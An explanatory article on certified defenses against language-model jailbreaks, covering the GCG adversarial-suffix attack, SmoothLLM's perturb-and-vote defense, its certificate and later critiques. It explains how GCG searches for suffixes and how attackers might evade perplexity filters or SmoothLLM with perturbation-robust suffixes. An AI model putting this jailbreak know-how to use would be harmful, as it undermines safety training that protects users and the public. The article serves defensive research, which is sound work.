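# Randomized smoothing and certified defenses for language model prompts

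## What is randomized smoothing, and why is text harder than images?

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by running it on many randomly altered copies of an input and taking a vote over the results. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019 and proved that no sufficiently small change to an image can overturn the vote. Since 2023, several groups have tried to apply it to large language model prompts to stop jailbreaks, but this has proved much harder than applying it to images.

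### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, trying role-plays and pretexts and keeping whatever worked. These jailbreaks are semantic attacks, because they work through the meaning of their wording.

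An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. The request can be written in plain words, without a plausible story to justify it. Experiments commonly use suffixes of about 20 tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a word or part of a word), and one suffix can work for many different requests.

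*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such suffixes with an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker picks a target opening for the answer, beginning "Sure, here is", because a model that has started to comply usually continues. GCG then searches for the suffix that makes this opening most probable, by minimizing the loss −log p(target | request + suffix). In each round, it uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It samples a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, but suffixes tuned on small open models also worked on commercial ones. The attack produced harmful output for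 99 of 100 test behaviors on the open model Vicuna, and its transfer success reached up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude, all in their 2023 versions. Those models are obsolete, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes GCG as a standard benchmark.

Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, which can be a program or a model, decides which answers count, and the choice of judge strongly affects the rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG against Vicuna on 50 requests and scored the results with three judges. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, gave 90%. A trained classifier gave 36%, and a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 34%. The rate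 also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 60% of the time if the attacker gets 90 independent tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are not valid for reasons of this sort. A drop from 90% to 10% is informative within one experiment, but may not be if the two numbers come from different papers.

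### Empirical defenses and certificates

Most defenses are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against the attacks available at the time and find that they hold. These tests don't rule out that a different attack would succeed. This approach has a poor track record in computer vision. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that stronger attacks broke six of the nine defenses accepted at one major 2018 conference, months before it took place, and that attackers broke another thirteen defenses soon after.

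A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows. For a classifier f and an input x, the usual property is that the label does not change: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks and certificates bound the true robustness from opposite sides. If an attack flips the label on 40% of a test set and a certificate covers 30% of it, the true robustness is between 30% and 60%.

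A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. An input that an attacker has already tampered with can therefore be certified too. A filter that labeled every prompt safe would have an unlimited certified radius but would stop no attacks. Most certification methods are also conservative, so they may fail to certify an input whose label no attack could change.

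### Smoothing an image classifier

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first certificate of this type in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They borrowed from differential privacy, which adds noise to a database computation so that no single record changes the output by much. They treated pixels as the records, added a noise layer to the network, and averaged the network's scores over many draws of the noise. A prediction is certified if the top label's average would stay above every other label's under the worst shift the attacker could cause. This was the first certified defense to work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

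Their radius was smaller than it had to be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the exact radius, and its version became the standard form of the method.

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of every copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, on each copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the output of the smoothed classifier. If its lead could easily be chance, the procedure abstains.
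3. Estimate p_A, the probability that the base classifier gives the top label, A, to a noisy copy. Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so the procedure uses a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues picked the label with 100 copies and then drew 100,000 more for the bound, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.
4. If the bound on p_A is above one half, convert it into a radius.

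For two classes the conversion is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is the point below which 90% of a standard normal distribution lies.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker shifts the image by some δ, so the noisy copies now scatter around x + δ. The defender knows only that the base classifier answers A with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x. The worst case is the classifier that fits this fact but answers A least often around x + δ. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, shows that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side the attacker is moving away from. That reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after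 a shift of length ‖δ‖ the share of copies still on A's side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The real classifier answers A at least as often as the worst one, so A keeps its majority for any shift within this bound.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3, label A keeps at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the guarantee ends, because in the worst case the vote would be split evenly. Cohen and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and measure distance as the square root of the summed squared changes. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of 163 of the 255 brightness levels in one pixel value, or about 16 levels in each of a hundred pixel values.

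The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size. The formula is also tight, meaning that p_A alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. But certification takes a lot of computation. Even if all 100 copies in a vote agree, the confidence bound on p_A is only about 0.933 at the same 0.1% error rate, which limits the radius to 0.75 for σ = 0.5. Reaching a radius of four σ takes roughly 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.15 seconds for a vote over 100 copies without a certificate.

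Smoothing also lowers accuracy, even though the base classifier was trained on noisy images. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 49% were both correctly labeled and certified at that radius. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners almost never used the leading image defenses, including smoothing, because of their heavy computation, lost accuracy and narrow threat models.

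Smoothing works on images because noise much larger than the attack can still leave the picture recognizable. Large images tolerate noise especially well, since many of their pixels repeat one another's information, whereas a forty-word prompt has little of that redundancy.

### Counting edits

Gaussian noise can't be added to tokens, because they are entries in a fixed vocabulary with no values in between. The distance between two texts therefore has to be a count. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If an extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, edit distance records one change, while a position-by-position comparison finds a mismatch nearly everywhere. The certified radius becomes a whole number of word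 or token changes, and random edits replace the Gaussian noise.

Several groups built certificates this way before jailbreaks became a concern, mostly for classifiers that sort film reviews by sentiment or news items by topic. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word at random with one of its near neighbors in meaning. A word's neighbors largely overlap with those of its synonyms, so an attacker who swaps synonyms can shift the vote by at most a computable amount. On a set of film reviews, an undefended classifier scored 91% on clean text and 20.1% under a synonym attack. With SAFER, 87.35% of the reviews had a correct and certified label, even if the attacker could change every word. The guarantee covers only substitutions from the defender's list of synonyms.

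Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed that assumption with a method called RanMASK. It blanks out randomly chosen words in each copy, and when the blanks cover all the altered words, the copy is identical to one made from the clean text. The attacker may put anything in the altered positions, including misspellings. The certified radii are small. For more than half of the texts, the guarantee covers any change to five words in a news item or two words in a short film review.

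RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, deletes each element of a sequence with a fixed probability, so two sequences that differ by a few edits often become identical. Deletion alone can certify against insertions and substitutions too. On malware detection, where the elements are the bytes of a program file, RS-Del correctly labeled 91% of test files with a certified radius of 128 edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the certificate to text classification with more than two classes. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before a classifier fails.

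All these methods depend on how well the base classifier handles damaged text. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the language model itself fill in the blanks in each copy before classifying it, or remove the blanks when too few words remain. With up to 5% of the words altered, this raised certified accuracy over RanMASK by 11.5% on film reviews and by 26.3% on news. They acknowledge that it also adds computation to an already slow method.

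### Attackers with nothing to hide

The image attacks that motivated smoothing are supposed to be invisible. An altered stop sign must still look like a stop sign to a person, so a certificate with a small radius covers much of what a defender worries about. Earlier text certificates carried over this assumption and dealt with synonym swaps or a few changed words. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the assumption does not fit jailbreaks. The attacker writes the prompt, so there is no human reader to deceive. An adversarial suffix can be obvious gibberish and longer than the request it follows.

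A majority vote under random masking can be certified only if more than half of the masked copies contain no altered words and still get the right label. Masking 90% of a 40-word text leaves four words in each copy. If the attacker has changed 5 of the 40 words, 57% of the copies contain no altered words, so certification is barely possible. If the attacker has changed 20, only 5% do, and certification is impossible however good the classifier is.

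Deletion has the same problem. For more than half of the copies to lose all 20 tokens of a suffix, each token's chance of deletion must exceed 96.6%. A 40-token request would then keep one or two tokens per copy, too few for anyone to tell what it asked. The 128-edit certificate for malware needs an even higher deletion rate under a majority vote, above 99.4%, but a program file has so many bytes that what remains is still usable. Chen and colleagues compute certificates of this general type for language model safety filters and report average radii of a few tokens.

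### A vote needs a judge

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so its votes are easy to count. Because a language model writes free text, running it on a hundred altered copies of a prompt may well produce a hundred different answers with one vote each.

Before taking a vote, the defender has to reduce every answer to a label. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) runs a language model on randomly perturbed copies of the prompt and labels each answer with a judge, a function JB that returns 1 if the answer is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The vote is over these labels. Researchers have used string matching, other language models, trained classifiers and human labelers as judges. Any guarantee about the vote is a guarantee about the judge's verdicts, and these can differ widely between judges, as with the GCG results on Vicuna, which were 90% by one judge and 34%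 by another.

A defender can avoid judging answers by working on the prompt alone. Kumar and colleagues build their erase-and-check procedure around a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe. Their guarantee therefore covers whether the filter flags the prompt, not what the language model would have answered.

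## How does SmoothLLM work, and what did it achieve?

SmoothLLM makes altered copies of a prompt, judges the model's answer to each, and takes a vote over those judgments. It exploits the fact that GCG suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey and colleagues released it in October 2023, less than three months after GCG, and presented it as the first algorithm designed to stop jailbreaks.

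GCG tunes each token of a suffix to work with the exact tokens around it. A typo can also change how the model splits the nearby text into tokens, so it may destroy several of the tuned tokens at once. Typos do much less damage to the harmful request, since a language model can usually still read it. Once typos have broken the suffix, a safety-trained model tends to refuse the request.

Robey and colleagues ran GCG on two open models from 2023, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion), using requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They then altered between 5% and 20% of the characters in each suffix. The attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every setting, and with 10% of the characters altered, it fell below 1% for some kinds of alteration.

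### The algorithm

A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains an adversarial suffix, or where it starts, so SmoothLLM can alter any part of the prompt. It applies one of three perturbations, using random characters from an alphabet of 100 (letters, digits, punctuation and spaces). The examples here use a 32-character question with q = 10%, which rounds down to three changes.

| Perturbation | What it does | Example |
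|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds a random character next to each of q% of the characters, picked at random | Whic%h planet has thKe most moon:s? |
| Swap | Replaces q% of the characters, picked at random, with random ones | Whi%h planet has tKe most moo:s? |
| Patch | Replaces one unbroken stretch, q% of the prompt long, with random characters | Which pl@7Xt has the most moons? |

GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, a swap perturbation replaces 16 characters in each copy, on average about nine of them in the suffix.

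Besides N and q, the algorithm has one more setting, a margin γ, which is normally one half.

1. Make N copies of the prompt P and perturb each one independently. Call the results Q₁ to Q_N.
2. Run the language model on every copy, which gives N answers.
3. Label each answer 1 (jailbreak) or 0 with the judge JB.
4. Take the vote: V = 1 if (1/N) · Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise.
5. Pick at random one of the answers whose label equals V, and return it to the user.

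Suppose an attacker adds a GCG suffix to a request for a phishing email, and the defender uses N = 5 copies. The model writes the email for copy 3 and refuses the other four, so the labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The share of 1s is 0.2, which is below one half, so V = 0 and the user receives one of the four refusals. If the suffix had still worked in three copies, the share would have been 0.6, V would have been 1, and the user would have received one of the three phishing emails.

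A vote of 1 therefore doesn't block the answer. The judge that Robey and colleagues use for GCG gives a 1 to any answer without a stock refusal phrase, including a normal answer to a harmless question, which the user should receive. With this judge, SmoothLLM answers or refuses according to what the model did with most of the copies.

Voting helps only if most copies break the attack. If an attack survives in each copy with probability 20%, it gets through a vote of five copies 5.8% of the time and a vote of ten 0.6% of the time. If it survives with probability 60%, it gets through a vote of five 68% of the time, which is worse than running a single altered copy. The attack has to survive in more than half the copies, so ties count as refusals, and with two copies it has to survive in both. SmoothLLM's certificate combines this calculation with an assumption about how many changed characters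 break a suffix.

### Results against suffix attacks

Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues tried two to ten copies and values of q from 5% to 20%, with five trials of each combination. With swaps and more than six copies, the attack success rate fell below 1% on both models. Two copies, one more than an undefended model runs, already made a large difference at q = 10%:

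| Model | No defense | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches did worst, presumably because a single stretch can miss most of the suffix.

The two-copy results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which altering 10% of a suffix cut the jailbreak rate below 1%. If two copies both had to count as jailbreaks and 13.9% of attacks still got through on Vicuna, then at least 13.9% of single copies with 10% swaps counted as jailbreaks. In their text, Robey and colleagues also attribute the figure below 1% to insertions and patches, but the chart's caption attributes it to swaps. They describe running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies to make that chart, so it probably shows the effect of voting as well as the brittleness of a single suffix. GCG suffixes are brittle either way, but one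 random alteration is a weaker defense than the chart suggests.

The same team also tested suffixes tuned on Vicuna against commercial models from 2023. Without a defense, 28.7% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on PaLM-2, 5.6% on GPT-4 and less than 2% on two versions of Claude. With SmoothLLM, all these rates fell below 1%. SmoothLLM also cut the success rates of two other suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to nearly zero. RandomSearch tries random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely, while AmpleGCG uses a model trained to write suffixes.

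Some of these figures make the defense look better than it is. For the headline chart, Robey and colleagues tried six values of N and five of q and plotted the best combination, so they tuned the settings on the same attacks they reported. This probably matters little for Vicuna and Llama 2, since every swap setting with more than six copies did well. The test requests are also repetitive. Robey and colleagues counted 24 nearly identical requests for bomb-building instructions among the 520 in AdvBench.

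The judge is a bigger concern. For the open models, it checks only for 13 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Robey and colleagues' published code uses this check twice, first to take the vote and then to score the answer that the vote selects. The check matches a phrase anywhere in the answer, so a harmful answer that included "As an example" would count as a refusal, because "As an" is on the list.

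Even so, the effect on GCG does not depend on this judge. The team repeated the test on JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests and uses the same judge for every defense it compares. GCG's success rate there was only 58% against undefended Vicuna, and SmoothLLM reduced it to 1%.

Robey and colleagues' claims became more modest over time. They claimed attack success rates below one percentage point and provable guarantees in the 2023 abstract, but "improved robustness" against four attacks in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

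### A perplexity filter did as well on GCG

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A filter can reject such prompts before the chat model sees them.

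Robey and colleagues used JailbreakBench to compare SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter and a defense that deletes every word not in a dictionary. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in the benchmark, and ran SmoothLLM with N = 10 and q = 5%. The table gives GCG's success rate in percent.

| Model | No defense | Dictionary words only | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
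|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 23.75 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The gap between 0.5% and 0.75% is one success in 400 attempts, which is too small to be meaningful. In another table with the same settings, SmoothLLM's rate on GPT-4 is 3% rather than 0%. The filter uses far less compute because it needs one pass over the prompt and generates no text, whereas SmoothLLM generates ten answers to every prompt. There was little reason to prefer SmoothLLM against GCG alone.

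The case for SmoothLLM over a perplexity filter has to rest on attacks other than GCG, because attackers can get past the filter by writing text that looks less strange. Robey's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that a perplexity filter on Llama 2 let through 1% of GCG attacks but 73% of attacks that combined a written prompt with a suffix found by random search. SmoothLLM also did better than the filter on PAIR, but it only roughly halved that attack's success on Vicuna. In Pratap and colleagues' tests on six newer open models, SmoothLLM gave no overall protection against ordinary-language jailbreaks.

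### Accuracy, garbled copies and running time

SmoothLLM always answers a damaged version of the user's prompt, even if the question was harmless. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. With patches, q = 5% and N = 20, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna.

These losses come from the gentlest perturbation, which is also the weakest against GCG. Swaps gave the best protection on Vicuna, but with ten copies at the same q, they reduced accuracy by 14.6 points to 62.1% on Llama 2 and by 11.3 points to 66.1% on Vicuna. Guessing scores 50% on this test.

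The results on two other tests only weakly support Robey and colleagues' description of the defended and undefended scores as particularly close. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, at q = 5% and N = 20. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, scores hardly moved, but the undefended models scored only 51.6% and 52.9%, so they had little accuracy to lose. On a fourth test, which measured how well models follow instructions, performance fell steadily as q rose.

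Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* that SmoothLLM also tends to refuse harmless requests. They point out that models are rarely if ever trained on text with random characters scattered through it, so their behavior on such text is hard to predict. Their method repairs each copy before the model answers, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it.

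Too much noise can make the defense look worse at stopping attacks. With four copies or fewer, q = 20% sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than smaller values of q. Robey and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often could not make sense of the prompt. In one case it replied that the question contained "a series of unrelated words and symbols". That reply is not a jailbreak, but the judge counted it as one because it has none of the 13 refusal phrases. Such errors account for part of the measured attack success at high q. Robey and colleagues describe these prompts as past the incoherency threshold and advise keeping q small enough for the request to stay readable.

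SmoothLLM needs N answers where an undefended model needs one. The published running times make this look cheap:

| Model and GPU | N = 2 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna on an A100 | 3.5–3.7 seconds | about 4.2 seconds |
| Llama 2 on an A6000 | 3.3 seconds | 4.3–4.4 seconds |

Using five times as many copies of the prompt increased the running time by less than a fifth on Vicuna and by about a third on Llama 2. The increase was small because Robey and colleagues' code runs all the copies through the GPU in one batch, which adds little time if the GPU would otherwise have been partly idle. A busy service fills its batches with other users' prompts, so the extra copies would take capacity away from those users. The published table also includes no running time for an undefended model.

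Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, and that the defender needs five to six orders of magnitude fewer queries. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, which takes 90 minutes on an A100 or two hours on an A6000. Dividing 256,000 by ten or twenty copies, however, gives a difference of only about four orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out how often each side must run its queries. An attacker can reuse a suffix for many requests, while the defender runs N copies of every prompt from every user, and nearly all of those prompts are harmless.

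### The tilted vote

The accuracy loss comes from answering damaged copies, so one fix is to use the copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues describe a similar variant, the tilted vote. It raises the margin to γ = (N − 1)/N, so that V = 1 only if all N answers count as jailbreaks. If V = 0, the model answers the original prompt. They report that this variant followed instructions as well as the undefended model for every q they tried. With N = 10 and q = 5%, GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench was 0% on Vicuna and at most 2% on the other three models.

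The procedure as described should not produce these results. If a prompt has a brittle suffix, the model refuses most of the ten altered copies, so V = 0. The variant then gives the model the original prompt, with the suffix intact, and the user receives the harmful answer. If V = 1 instead, all ten answers count as jailbreaks and the user receives one of them. Leaving aside randomness in the model's answers, neither outcome turns a successful attack into a refusal, so GCG should have succeeded on Vicuna at least 58% of the time, its success rate with no defense.

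Robey's dissertation repeats the description unchanged. Robey and colleagues' published code doesn't resolve the problem, because it contains only the ordinary vote. It fixes the threshold at one half, returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority, and never runs the model on the clean prompt. An independent version in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* also uses the ordinary vote, with three copies and 10% swaps by default.

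The most likely explanation is that the description has the condition backwards. Suppose the model answers the clean prompt only when V = 1, meaning that it refused none of the altered copies, and otherwise the user receives one of the refusals. A single refusal would then stop a brittle suffix, and most harmless questions would get an answer to the clean prompt, which would fit the reported numbers much better. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule in their own method, but with a simple majority. The model answers the original question if it answered more than half of the copies, and otherwise the user gets a refusal. Requiring the model to answer all ten copies would be stricter, and one mistaken refusal would turn away a harmless question.

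## What does SmoothLLM's certificate prove?

SmoothLLM's certificate is a formula for the probability that the vote stops a given adversarial suffix. It holds only if the suffix stops working once a fixed number of its characters change, which Robey and colleagues assume but do not prove. Depending on that number, the formula can give a probability close to 100% or close to zero.

### The assumption

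Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If k = 5, the jailbreak still works with up to four characters changed and fails with five or more, regardless of which characters they are. The value of k depends on the suffix, the request it is attached to, and the target model.

The quantity they calculate is the defense success probability, or DSP. This is the probability that the answer SmoothLLM returns is not a jailbreak, according to the judge:

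DSP(P) = Pr[JB(SmoothLLM(P)) = 0].

The prompt P, including its suffix, stays the same throughout. The only randomness comes from the alterations that SmoothLLM makes to its copies.

### From one copy to the vote

The first step is to find α, the probability that a single altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and a swap perturbation picks M of the m positions at random. The number of picked positions that land in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

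Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to pick i positions inside the suffix and the other M − i outside it, and the denominator counts all possible picks.

A picked character doesn't always change, because the random replacement can happen to be the same character. With an alphabet of v characters, it differs with probability (v − 1)/v. So α adds up, over every i from k upward, the chance of hitting i suffix positions times the chance that at least k of those i replacements differ from the original:

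α = Σᵢ Pr[X = i] · Pr[Binomial(i, (v − 1)/v) ≥ k].

The second step is the vote. SmoothLLM alters its N copies independently, so the number of disarmed copies behaves like the number of heads in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies are disarmed:

DSP = Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Robey and colleagues print the first factor of the hypergeometric formula as C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), in both the proposition and its proof. This must be a typo, because the printed version gives an α below 0.001 for every setting in their charts, yet the charts show high success probabilities. Pratap and colleagues repeat the error in their audit.

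For their charts, Robey and colleagues used the average GCG prompt for Llama 2, so m = 168, m_S = 96 and v = 100. With q = 10%, M is 16, and the corrected formula gives these results:

| k | α (one copy) | DSP, N = 10 | DSP, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.992 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.795 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 0.618 | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.410 | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| 12 | 0.096 | 0.13% | under 0.001% |

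At k = 5, the attack fails on nearly every copy, and the chance that it works on six or more of ten copies is about one in 20 billion. At k = 12, the attack fails on a copy only if at least 12 of that copy's 16 swaps land in the suffix and change it, which happens less than a tenth of the time. The attack therefore almost never fails on five or more of the ten copies.

Extra copies make chance less likely to overturn the expected majority. This helps the defender if α is above one half and the attacker if α is below it, although ties give the defender a slight advantage when N is small and even. Going from 10 copies to 20 therefore raises the DSP at k = 9 and lowers it at k = 10.

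The tipping point is close to the average number of suffix characters that a copy changes, which is roughly q times the length of the suffix. So the certificate covers suffixes that break when less than about q percent of their characters change. A defender can cover more suffixes by raising q. At q = 15%, each copy changes about 14 suffix characters, which is enough to break a suffix with k = 12, but the model then has to answer questions with 15% of their characters scrambled. If q drops from 10% to 5%, the share of copies in which a suffix with k = 8 breaks falls from 79% to under 1%.

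Robey and colleagues derive a similar formula for patches, where α comes from counting the starting positions at which the patch covers enough of the suffix. For k = 5 and q = 10%, α is only 0.60, because about 40% of patches cover fewer than five suffix characters. This agrees with the poor results for patches in their experiments. For k = 12, however, α is still about 0.55, because most patches that touch the suffix lie entirely inside it and change nearly 16 characters. Ten copies would then stop the attack about 75% of the time with patches, compared with 0.13% with swaps, so the better perturbation depends on k, which the defender doesn't know.

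### How this differs from an image certificate

An image certificate covers every altered image within its radius, including alterations nobody has thought of yet, so the defender only needs to know the attack's size.

The SmoothLLM calculation starts from the attacker's finished prompt and needs the k of its suffix. The defender can't measure k for a suffix nobody has written yet, and hardly needs it for a suffix they already have, since running the model on a few hundred altered copies would give a direct estimate of α. The formula still shows how N and q affect the result, but it doesn't set a limit on what an attacker can do.

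Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption and write that SmoothLLM and randomized smoothing are not directly comparable. They note that SmoothLLM deals with generated text, jailbreaks and random characters, whereas randomized smoothing deals with labels, adversarial examples and, usually, continuous noise. The k-instability assumption about the attack matters more than any of these differences. Other researchers have certified safety filters for language models without such an assumption by smoothing a classifier and counting edits, although their certified radii are small.

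The evidence for small values of k is also weak. Robey and colleagues support the assumption with their experiment on damaged suffixes, in which altering 10% of the characters brought the jailbreak rate below 1%. In a 96-character suffix, that is about nine characters. If k is 9, ten copies at q = 10% stop the attack 86% of the time. Their charts of the guarantee use smaller values of k (2, 5 and 8).

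The proof also has a smaller gap. The definition of k-instability covers changes only to the suffix, but SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. At q = 10%, about seven of the 16 swaps land in the request, and the proof assumes they have no effect. Damage to the request probably helps the defender in most cases, because a model can't fulfill an unintelligible request. But the damage can also produce a confused reply that a keyword judge counts as a jailbreak.

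An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM would look for a suffix with a large k. GCG doesn't do this, because it tunes each suffix only on the exact, unaltered text. Robey and colleagues themselves propose adding randomness to the search, so that it favors suffixes that still work after alteration. They also propose attacks that carry meaning. A role-play has no separate suffix, and a few typos seldom change its meaning, so its k could easily exceed the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes. The proposition requires k to be no larger than that number. When k is larger, Pratap and colleagues write, the certificate is "silent" and the user gets whatever protection the model itself provides.

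They also see an advantage in this kind of guarantee over good benchmark results alone, because it has a written condition that an operator can test before relying on the defense.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the condition and found that it doesn't hold exactly. They took 500 harmful requests, generated attacks with GCG and PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured the attack success rate as they changed more and more characters. It fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero, with no sudden drop at any particular k. The curves fit

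ASR(k) ≈ a · e^(−bk) + c,

where c is the share of attacks that seem to survive any number of changes. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013.

They explain this shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change independently has probability p of hitting one, the attack still works after k changes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which decays exponentially. The fitted values of b correspond to a p of about 31% for swaps and 11% for patches. The value for patches is presumably lower because neighboring characters often belong to the same critical or unimportant stretch.

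A smooth average curve is compatible with k-instability, because the average over 500 suffixes would also decline smoothly if each suffix had its own sharp threshold and the thresholds varied. But the critical-character explanation is more plausible than one in which a suffix keeps working after every possible set of five changes and fails after every possible set of six.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict condition with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if an altered copy in which at least k suffix characters have changed still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. This definition takes in damage to the request too, since it refers to the whole altered copy. Splitting the copies by the number of suffix positions hit, and assuming the worst for those with fewer than k hits, gives a lower bound:

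α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

The bound keeps the same vote formula and uses the correct hypergeometric distribution. It ignores the 1% chance that a replacement character is the same as the original, which makes it very slightly too high. A second, tighter version uses the fitted curve to account for copies with fewer than k hits, many of which also fail.

"Towards Realistic Guarantees: A Probabilistic Certificate for SmoothLLM" describes the original assumption as "overly conservative", but only part of it is. The assumption is pessimistic that every attack survives fewer than k changes, but optimistic that every attack fails after k changes. The paper relaxes the optimistic part, so for the same k, any ε above zero gives a lower guarantee than the original formula did.

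The paper's case study shows how a company might use the result. The company wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with at least 95% probability and accepts ε = 0.05.

1. Solve 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 ≤ 0.05. This gives k ≥ 5.49, so the company sets k = 6.
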